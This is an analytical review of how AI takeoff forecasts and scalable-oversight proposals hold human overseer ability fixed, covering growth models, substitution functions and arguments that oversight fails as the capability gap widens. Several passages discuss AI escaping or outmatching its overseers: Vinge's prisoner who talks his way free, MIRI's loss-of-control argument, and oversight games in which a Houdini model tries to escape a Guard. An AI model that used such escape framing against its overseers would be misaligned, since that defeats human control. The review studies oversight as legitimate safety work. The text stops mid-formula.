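# The fixed-human assumption in AI takeoff models and oversight proposals

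## What the assumption is and where it came from

The fixed-human assumption is the premise, stated or not, that human ability stays constant while AI ability grows. It appears in forecasts of how fast AI will advance and in proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Writers seldom argue for it, and usually hold human ability constant to focus on AI.

Suppose a programmer's job is to approve code that AI systems write. An early system submits forty-line changes, and she reads every line, runs the tests and occasionally catches a mistake. A later system submits four thousand lines at a time, using a technique she has never seen. She can still approve the code, but she has much less idea whether she should. After a few more generations of AI, her approval carries almost no information about whether the code is good. This story assumes that her ability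 to check code stays fixed. She never learns the new technique, her testing tools never improve, and no second AI system helps her read the first one's code. If any of these things changed, the story may end differently, or it may end the same way some years later.

### Takeoff, oversight and the gap

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or the speed of that change. Views on the speed differ widely. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and in *Stuck In Throat* he summarized Yudkowsky's view that an AI would probably go from much stupider than people to much smarter "in less than a week". Hanson found this the hardest part to believe because it was so far out of proportion to earlier growth rates. The speed also limits how much people can change during takeoff. In a week a programmer cannot learn much, and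 nobody can build her better tools. In ten years she could retrain several times, and in thirty a generation with different genes could grow up.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Supervision here mostly means feedback, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as examples. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which outputs are good. If those people cannot tell a good output from one that merely looks good, training rewards outputs for looking good. Most proposals therefore use AI to help the supervisor, for instance by having two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

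The capability gap is the difference in ability, either in speed or in kind, between an AI system and whoever oversees it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) illustrates a gap in speed by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also describes a gap in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of the dog's own time, would arrive at any human insight. The programmer faces both gaps, because she gets more code than she has time to read and would not understand some of it however long she had.

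If a(t) is AI ability at time t and h is the human overseer's ability, the gap between them is a(t) − h. The fixed-human assumption is that h is constant, so the gap widens exactly as fast as AI improves. If h can change too, the gap widens only while AI ability grows faster than human ability. Treating ability as a single number is crude. Hanson asked in the same debate whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarise what different AIs can do, and the same doubt applies to people.

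If AI ability a(t) doubles every year and a device doubles the overseer's ability h once, the ratio of a(t) to h reaches any given level one year later than it otherwise would. More generally, if AI ability doubles every T years, multiplying h by a factor c causes a delay of T × log₂(c) years, so a 50 per cent improvement in the overseer delays it by about seven months when AI ability doubles yearly. The blogger niplav makes this point against brain implants in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, arguing that a twofold advantage for the supervisor disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. That is correct for a one-off gain, but it does not apply to an overseer who keeps improving, and it leaves open how useful the extra time would be.

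### Three readings of "h is constant"

The letter h hides an ambiguity about what stays constant.

On the *fixed-biology* reading, the human brain and the genes behind it stay the same. This is the safest version of the assumption, because human brains have changed little over recorded history and nobody has yet re-engineered one to think better.

On the *fixed-skill* reading, the assumption is that what a person can do with her own trained mind and no help stays constant. This is doubtful, because people learn and whole populations change. *SRG 4*, a discussion guide from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Gene editing did not cause that rise, but some of it may still be biological, since better nutrition and less lead are among the proposed causes. Biology and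 skill therefore can't be completely separated.

The *fixed-system* reading holds fixed the person together with everything she works with. The engineer Engelbart supplied the vocabulary for this in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He called the unit that solves problems the H-LAM/T system, meaning a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He considered anyone who functions in a modern society already "considerably augmented". A figure in his report gives experimental results for "de-augmenting" a person by tying a brick to the pencil.

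In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered hard multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They did this alone and then with a chatbot that often made mistakes. With the chatbot they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they had alone, and about 10 points higher than the chatbot by itself. Adding the chatbot changed the system, while the participants' biology stayed the same and their training hardly changed. The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per task. On each task, the researchers excluded one person who did too well without help, because the design called for people who knew less than the model. The person excluded from the exam task scored 84 per cent against 57 for the others, and the person excluded from the story task scored 89 against 49, so h varied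 even among ten people hired for the same work.

An argument may depend on only one reading of the assumption. Someone who argues that AIs will surpass people because an AI can redesign its own architecture and a person cannot is assuming that human biology is fixed and that tools do not make up the difference. Someone who argues that the programmer will soon be unable to tell good code from bad must assume that the whole system stays fixed, including her tools, because better tools might let her tell. If the worry is that her AI assistant is deceiving her, the relevant measure is her unaided skill, meaning what she can still check with the assistant switched off.

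The best-supported reading of the assumption, that human brains have not changed, is also the least demanding. It does not imply that people's capacity to check AI output will stay the same. Engelbart's account of augmented work partly supports that inference, though. He divided the work into steps that happen entirely inside the person, steps that a tool carries out alone, and composites, which all break down into the other two kinds. However good a programmer's tools are, she still has to do some step herself, even if it is only reading a summary and deciding. If that step is the bottleneck, fixed biology can limit the whole system.

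Four routes could raise h. AI assistance gives an unmodified person a system that explains, checks or criticises another system's output. A brain–computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Genetic enhancement selects or edits embryos so that the children grow up with greater cognitive ability. Brain emulation scans a brain in fine detail and runs a working model of it on a computer. An overseer whose judgment improves by any of these routes is an augmented overseer, and a person who judges without any of them is an unaided human.

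### Augmentation in the early literature

Proposals for using machines to make people more intelligent predate the best-known argument about machines surpassing human intelligence. According to the reading list *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), Engelbart credits the phrase "intelligence amplifier" to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" appeared in 1956.

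Engelbart wrote for the US Air Force's research office when hardly anyone had a computer to themselves. He described an architect at a three-foot screen, moving walls and asking a computerised "clerk" whether the windows would dazzle drivers on the road below. By augmentation he meant better and faster comprehension of complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He did not propose to raise what he called native human intelligence, because he thought people's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". In the terms above, he held biology constant and let skill and system vary. He also planned a feedback loop in which researchers would pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones, starting with computer programmers.

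Three years later the statistician I. J. Good published the passage that most later discussions of takeoff descend from, and which Vinge quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The argument uses human ability only once, as a threshold for a(t) to cross. Good does not say whether the clever man has tools like Engelbart's workstation, and after a(t) crosses the threshold, the argument no longer depends on what the man can do.

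A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion tried rewriting Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person could improve people, who could then improve people further, and ordinary people would be left far behind. Others thought this worked about as well as the original, with some added caveats. One was that even a person of extraordinary general intelligence could not be expert in every field at once, because study takes time. The exercise shows that nothing in the form of Good's argument is specific to machines. Limiting it to machines requires a separate premise that they are much easier to improve than people are.

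Vinge did not make the fixed-human assumption in 1993. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last three involve people. He called the human-centred approach intelligence amplification and thought it very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest development problems. He suggested letting human–computer teams into chess tournaments, and said that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He had hoped to show that amplification was safer than pure AI, but admitted that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather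 sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from predators.

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still included all the human routes in its comparison of paths to superintelligence. *SRG 4* summarises his views. He thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and that better-organised networks of people could also become more capable. He considered brain–computer interfaces unpromising because surgery is risky, eyes and ears are already hard to beat as input channels, and the bottleneck probably lies elsewhere in the brain. But he expected most of the paths to lead eventually to machine superintelligence.

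### Why later models left it out

Human augmentation was in the literature from the start, but authors who knew that literature well later treated the human as a constant. Several arguments made this seem harmless.

One of them concerns the long-run outcome. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that enhancing human cognition first is perhaps the most attractive path. But he denies that it would let people "keep up with the machines", because the physical limits on computing hardware are far above those on any brain, however enhanced. He adds that smarter people would do better computer science and so bring the machines sooner. If that is right, raising h also speeds up a(t), and an enhanced overseer may face a more capable AI than an unenhanced one would have faced on the same date. Bostrom still thinks enhancement is worthwhile on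 balance, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition. Leaving out h matters little for predicting where the curves end up, but it matters more for predicting what overseers can do in the years when a(t) is passing them.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, more directly attacked the idea that augmenting people with tools creates a feedback loop of improvement. He argued that Engelbart saw the symbols on the page but missed the much larger part of thinking that happens out of sight in the brain. If fighting the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of the labour of writing as Engelbart believed, a word processor expected to bring a 20 per cent improvement delivers 2 per cent, because it does not improve the part of the brain that comes up with good sentences. Improvements that small, he argued, do not set off further improvements. When Hanson asked whether modern office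 workers were really so little better off than those of 1950, Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 per cent gain would not impress him if it came only once.

The factor of ten is a supposition, not a measurement, and Yudkowsky conceded that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. More importantly, he was asking whether one group with better tools could pull away from the rest of the world. He thought not, but he granted that Engelbart's inventions had spread everywhere in "a broad slow cascade" and fed into ordinary economic growth. That describes an h that rises slowly for everybody. Such an improvement may make no practical difference to who wins a race to superintelligence, but it matters for whether reviewers can check code.

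His premise that software helps people type up their ideas but leaves the hard part to the brain is also dated, because a language model that drafts the argument or finds the bug does some of the hard part. This raises the question of whether to count that work as the human's or the AI's, which also came up in the *SRG 4* discussion. When one participant proposed that people working with ever better AI could keep AI development under control, another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If we count that way, whatever the programmer gains from her assistant goes into a(t), and h stays constant by definition. This is reasonable for measuring what machines can do, but wrong for measuring how well the programmer's reviews work, since those depend on what she and her assistant catch between them.

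Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to routes that change the brain itself. He wrote at the time that to turn an average user into an Engelbart, one would probably have to "rewire neural circuitry directly". The case against counting on those routes is mainly that they are too slow. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports augmentation but gives it no realistic chance of matching unrestrained AI. It compares the attempt to fitting cyborg parts to a horse in 1908 to race the Model T. This argument assumes that AI is unrestrained. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) takes up that condition, citing Yudkowsky's own suggestion that amplified human intelligence is a way out, perhaps the main one, if people first manage to delay the machines.

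## The human researcher in models of AI takeoff

Quantitative models of takeoff describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research, which yields better AI systems that do more research. People have three roles in these models. They supply labour by doing whatever research AI systems cannot yet do. Their ability defines the "human-level" threshold at which AI systems can take over the work. They are also the unit of measurement, because modellers express the output of AI systems as an equivalent number of human researchers.

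The effect of improving human researchers depends on their role in the model. If they supply labour, research speeds up. If they set the threshold that AI must reach, AI takes longer to reach it. If they are the unit for measuring AI systems, the same systems count as fewer researchers, which changes only the model's numbers.

### People as labour and as the finishing line

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He treated every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more computing power, or "compute", and guessed that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much of this effective compute as 20 per cent automation. In the median simulation, the transition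 took about three years. He projected full automation around 2040, but compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

In Davidson's model, human labour in software research grows by about 20 per cent a year at first, and by 25 per cent once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. Davidson treats this labour as independent of AI. He sets its growth rates in advance, and AI affects people only by taking over some of their tasks. When AI does half of the tasks, people put twice as much work into each of the others, which doubles total output. Abundant AI labour on the automated half can raise output further, but the remaining human tasks limit it to eight times the original level. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies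 output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, on Davidson's best guess about the strength of the bottleneck, by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Both limits are multiples of what people produced before automation, so a workforce twice as productive would double the minimum and maximum output.

Davidson's endpoint is AI that performs roughly every cognitive task as well as a human professional, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This definition fixes both the list of tasks and the professional. He acknowledges that the economy keeps adding new tasks, but the definition leaves unclear whether AI must match a professional from 2020 or a later one with better tools.

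### Research with nobody left in it

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts where Davidson's simulation ends. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. The starting point is AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. After that, software improves according to this growth law:

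Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α) and L = dS

- S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is how fast it is rising.
- R is the total research input, which combines L, the cognitive labour, with C, the compute available for experiments.
- α is the weight of labour in that combination.
- λ captures the losses when many researchers work in parallel and duplicate one another's efforts.
- β captures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.
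- a, b, c and d are constants that match the model to growth rates at the start.

Under this law, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λα is greater than β. Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which make each doubling about 3 per cent quicker than the last. The first doubling would take about eleven days, because Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months and that full automation speeds this up eightfold. As software nears its physical limits, returns fall and progress slows. Forethought estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion produces more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it produces more than ten.

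Experiment compute, C, stays constant. Labour, L, depends only on the level of software, so the model includes no human labour. Forethought also stipulates that there are "no pauses to help humans understand developments", to make development safe or to assess legal risks. The scenario doesn't include a programmer who approves AI-written code, so changes in her ability would not affect the forecast. The result is best read as the speed of a project in which review takes no time.

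The numbers in these models are still based on evidence about human researchers. Forethought's estimate of the returns to research begins with the history of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Adjustments for smarter AI, fixed hardware and other factors bring the analogous figure for an intelligence explosion to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that such estimates may credit researchers with some gains that depended on more compute, which was growing quickly over the same years.

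### Counting machines in researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. The compute available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and its efficiency improves about tenfold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They expect this difference to persist until AI effort equals human effort and afterwards.

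The comparison counts every improvement in chips and algorithms toward AI research effort but assumes that human effort keeps growing at its old rate, even though people use the same chips and algorithms. Correcting this changes little. If better tools doubled every researcher's output every year, the ratio of AI to human effort would still grow 12-fold each year, instead of 24-fold. A one-time doubling of human output would delay parity by less than three months. The fixed-human assumption is therefore fairly harmless for predicting when AI overtakes human research effort, as long as the 25-fold trend holds.

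Measuring AI labor in human researchers is ambiguous because a researcher's productivity can change. If AI assistants make a typical researcher twice as productive, an AI workforce equal to 100,000 researchers becomes equal to 50,000, though it does the same work. METR's time horizon has the same ambiguity because, as Epoch AI explains, it measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled human.

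### A threshold that moves with people

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the milestones in its model by comparison with people. AI first automates coding. It then acquires the "research taste" of the top human researcher, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

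This model lets compute grow but keeps the spread of human talent fixed, with a researcher at the very top worth about four median ones. Letting human ability change has odd results. If enhancement raised everybody's ability by the same amount, the threshold for superintelligence would rise by that amount too. If it raised only the best people, the threshold would rise by three times their gain, because their lead over the median would also grow. If it raised only the median professional, the threshold would fall. These shifts result from how superintelligence is defined and don't affect how dangerous a given system is.

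AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the coding milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, and leaves out engineers working with AI, which is how the company actually operates. A company could therefore pass the milestone while its engineers still added a great deal.

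Other recent work holds people constant deliberately, as a test condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress can keep accelerating on its own, so they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. They conclude that it cannot yet. Each extra point on an index of model capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, and engineers' reports imply about 9 per cent, though that figure has been rising. The test gives little evidence about what would happen if people improved at the same time.

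### What doubling human ability would do

Whether better people would make much difference depends on how well AI labour can replace theirs. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies one to compute and labour. The same function with human judgment in place of compute is:

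Y = [w · h^ρ + (1 − w) · M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, h is the input of human judgment and M is AI labour. The share w sets the weight on human judgment, and ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes and add up. At ρ = 0 the function takes the form Forethought used for R above, in which a scarce input slows growth but sets no ceiling. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one caps output however much there is of the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

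*Illustration 1: AI labour replaces human labour.* A company employs 1,000 researchers, and its AI systems do the work of another 100,000. If the two kinds of labour are interchangeable, the company has the equivalent of 101,000 researchers. Doubling each human researcher's output raises that to 102,000, a gain of about 1 per cent.

*Illustration 2: human judgment is necessary.* Suppose that AI work is of little use until people have decided which results to trust and what to try next. Let w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. As AI labour grows without limit, the term M^−0.2 approaches zero, and output approaches a ceiling of (0.5 · h^−0.2)^−5, which is 32h. Doubling h doubles this ceiling.

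The value −0.2 comes from Forethought's discussion of compute, so the figure of 32 is not an estimate about people. The figure is also very sensitive to ρ. The ceiling would be 2h at ρ = −1 and 1,024h at ρ = −0.1, but it is proportional to h in every case. The table uses the functions from the two illustrations to show how the gain from doubling h changes as AI labour grows.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Gain if AI can replace people | Gain if human judgment is necessary |
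|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

The values in the two columns start close together and then move in opposite directions. As AI labour accumulates, it makes augmenting people pointless if AI can replace them and more valuable if it cannot.

Published models differ in how they combine human and AI labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the additive form, where total labour is the number of people plus the number of AI copies the company can run. It applies this form only once an AI can perfectly substitute for a human researcher, so the conclusion that people hardly matter follows from the starting condition.

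METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows no substitution between tasks. AI never automates every task. People work only on the tasks it cannot do, and they are always the bottleneck because they are slower than the machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, treats human labour as an input that doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 per cent a year. In this model, doubling each person's output speeds up software progress by the same proportion whether AI does half of the tasks or 99 per cent of them. METR's ranges for the returns to labour imply a gain of between 7 and 27 per cent, well below 100 per cent because compute also contributes and extra labour has diminishing returns.

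*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed. It treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about six times what people would produce alone, and if it can do 90 per cent, to about 370 times. Doubling human output would double these limits. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion depend on how fast AI takes over new tasks and becomes more efficient to run, compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. The size of the human workforce is not among them. The conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that account for uncertainty in the inputs. A one-off doubling of human ability would make events happen sooner but would not change whether progress eventually accelerates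 or fizzles out. Continually rising human ability might change that, but Tadepalli's definition of an explosion excludes this case by holding human input fixed.

### Many copies or better researchers

Tadepalli rejects the first illustration's treatment of research as a quantity of labour, in which enough weak researchers equal one strong researcher. On that view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. Running more copies of an AI cannot make up for the tasks that none of them can do.

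Forethought's growth law lets extra copies substitute for better researchers, but it takes many copies. Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel speeds up progress by only about 23 per cent. Forethought also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Under the growth law, getting the same gain from extra median researchers would take about 400 times as many.

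Forethought routinely makes this conversion, counting an improvement in AI capability as the number of extra copies that would have had the same effect. This is reasonable for small steps, since one can observe how many average researchers match one who is slightly better. But chaining many such steps gives numbers of copies that nobody could test, and there is no data on researchers far beyond the human range. Tadepalli's objection seems right for research that depends on one person seeing something the others miss, and weaker for work that is easy to divide, such as trying thousands of variations on a training method.

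The same distinction applies to augmented people. Enhancement is worth only the 1 per cent in the first illustration if it just helps researchers do more of what AI already does. It is worth more if it lets them do something the AI systems cannot, and the sum of 101,000 is then the wrong way to count. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best people in some fields can do hundreds of times as much as their colleagues, although researchers differ only modestly in brain size and schooling. They use this to argue that smarter AI could bring large gains, but it is equally a reason to expect large gains from smarter people.

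### When compute is the scarce input

Both illustrations leave out the possibility that compute, rather than human or AI labour, is the main constraint. Research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. If compute and labour are strong complements, adding human or AI researchers without more compute soon stops helping.

The direct evidence is thin and contradictory. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. When they measure raw compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so compute and labour replace each other easily. When they instead count the experiments that compute allows near the size of the largest current models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one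 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute and that AI did no research labour before 2025. So even a precise answer would be about compute and human staff, and would not show how well AI labour replaces human judgment.

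The wider economic literature suggests values of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought calculates that these would cap software progress at 2 to 100 times its present pace, however many AI researchers there were. It considers the lower caps implausible and estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that most studies come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Another is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can rise while total compute stays fixed. Progress also did not slow over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. This weakens the objection that only near-frontier experiments count.

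Human ability can still matter when compute is scarce, because someone has to choose the experiments, and each choice is more important when a lab can run fewer of them. The AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive the fastest takeoffs because better taste lets a lab learn more from each experiment when extra coding no longer helps. Augmentation that improved people's research taste would be useful as long as their taste was better than the AI's.

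### Human review as a bottleneck

People can be necessary to AI research for two reasons. First, they may be able to do something that AI cannot. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as an example of why AI agents might help with only some parts of the research process. Second, a company or a law may require a person to approve the work, even when an AI could judge it as well. Human judgment is then a necessary complement to AI labour only because of the rule, and it limits research only as long as the rule lasts. The more AI work a company has waiting for approval, the more it gains by dropping the rule.

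MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decision-making to be a bottleneck. To convey how a tenfold acceleration would feel, they imagine the past century's technological change happening at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decision-making.

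If they are right, better reviewers help most where people hold up the research, and improving them also speeds up AI development. Suppose the programmer's approval is the slowest step, and augmentation lets her check twice as many changes to the same standard. Twice as many changes go through, and the next AI system arrives sooner. In the notation of the previous section, raising h raises a(t). Bostrom's warning that smarter people would bring advanced AI sooner applies to reviewers as well as inventors.

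She could also use the gain to check the same number of changes twice as thoroughly, provided she still understands the research well enough to check it. Development would then go no faster, but she would catch more mistakes. The growth laws leave out this benefit because they measure how much research gets done and have no term for whether anyone caught the errors in it. A company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to prefer using the gain to speed up development.

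## Arguments from the gap between AI and its overseers

A forecaster can leave people out of a takeoff model and still get the dates roughly right. Someone who argues that people will lose control of AI has to describe the people too, because the argument compares AI with whoever oversees it. A common version goes like this:

1. AI ability will keep growing well past the human level, with no limit nearby.
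2. The ability of AI's overseers will not grow.
3. Beyond some gap in ability, oversight fails.
4. Therefore, oversight will eventually fail.

In the notation used so far, a(t) rises, h stays constant, and oversight fails once a(t) − h passes some threshold G. Oversight therefore eventually fails unless AI levels off before the gap reaches G. Premise 2 is stronger than necessary, because the same conclusion follows if overseers and AI both improve at constant rates and AI's rate is higher.

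### Where the premises come from

All three premises appear in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. As evidence for continued growth, it cites the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It also cites advantages in hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brain size was limited by the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it interferes with walking.

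The birth canal is evidence for the fixed-biology reading of the assumption, but premise 2 requires the fixed-system reading, on which people's tools and helpers do not improve their oversight either. MIRI explicitly rejects one such improvement, calling plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound. But it does expect human knowledge to grow. It thinks alignment might take several generations of researchers, and it wants governments to halt AI development to give them time. Its version of premise 2 is therefore that people cannot improve enough in the few years available.

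Bostrom accepts premise 1 but not premise 2. In his essay for The Conversation, he hopes that genetic engineering and better institutions will make people more competent before they oversee the transition to machine intelligence. He denies only that enhanced people could keep up with the machines. That weaker claim is enough for the gap argument, but he does not conclude from it that oversight must fail. He also thinks developers' understanding of an AI depends on how they build it. He would prefer them to work from mathematical principles, because brute computing power can produce a working AI that nobody understands. If he is right, G is not constant, and the same people could oversee a more capable system whose design made it easier to understand.

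Premise 3 covers two kinds of failure, and one is a failure of feedback. MIRI argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training models on people's judgments, fails completely once people are not smart enough to understand what the AI proposes. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

In the other kind of failure, the overseer loses a contest with the AI. MIRI uses a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who notes that chess programs now beat any human player and asks his audience to imagine the whole world as a larger board. The comparison is imperfect because chess players have the same role, whereas an overseer can choose which tasks the AI gets, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. MIRI replies that the real world is worse for the weaker side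 than chess is, since it offers the stronger side far more options. When the gap is small enough to test, experiments can show whether the overseer's advantages or the AI's additional options matter more.

A capability gap is also different from a shortage of oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight it gets. Expertise, staff and monitoring tools add to oversight capacity, which automation could raise or lower. A company may also leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence. So a wider capability gap need not widen the oversight gap, and enhancing the overseer need not narrow it. But the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) doubt that review capacity will keep up with the volume of AI output.

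### An IQ of 200 against 2,000

Some sceptics accept that people can change but argue that the change would be too small to matter. They doubt that a person enhanced to an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000, because we would not expect someone with an IQ of 80 to control someone with an IQ of 200, even though that gap is much smaller.

The objection is that a(t) − h would still be larger than G after any realistic increase in h. The figure of 2,000 is not meaningful as a literal IQ score, because IQ tests rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores followed a normal curve that far out, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200. A score of 2,000 would be 127 standard deviations above the average, far beyond anything a test could measure.

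One reply is that the enhanced person would have to help design such an AI to share her goals, so that nobody needed to control it. This makes her extra ability more useful, since design is a research problem. But somebody still has to check that the design worked, which is a form of oversight.

Another reply is that the gap can be crossed in small steps. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the labour that goes into oversight grows along with AI ability. People would align a system not much smarter than themselves, that system would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on. The post suggests ways a weaker overseer could grade a stronger system. Several agents that can each handle 12-month research tasks might together grade one that handles 24-month tasks. Or the overseer could ask the system to forecast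 past events without telling it the outcomes.

A commenter under the post objected that this still requires a sharp overseer at the start, and that people lack one. The author replied that the first system need not do much more work than people can evaluate. I. J. Good had allowed for this kind of help in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). If such a chain works, human ability matters only at the first link, so the comparison between 200 and 2,000 is relevant only if a link fails.

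### Putting numbers on the gap

The size of gap that an overseer can manage depends on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play games in which one player, the Guard, oversees another, the Houdini. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer (E_G) and one as the overseen AI (E_H). The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's probability of winning is:

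p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the AI is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins one game in eleven, or 9 per cent. Another 400 points reduces that to one in 101. Each extra point makes success slightly less likely, and the formula has no threshold at which oversight suddenly fails, so the value of G depends on how much risk someone decides is acceptable.

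These ratings measure skill at a particular game. To connect them with general ability, g, Engels and colleagues used a line with a plateau at each end:

- E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

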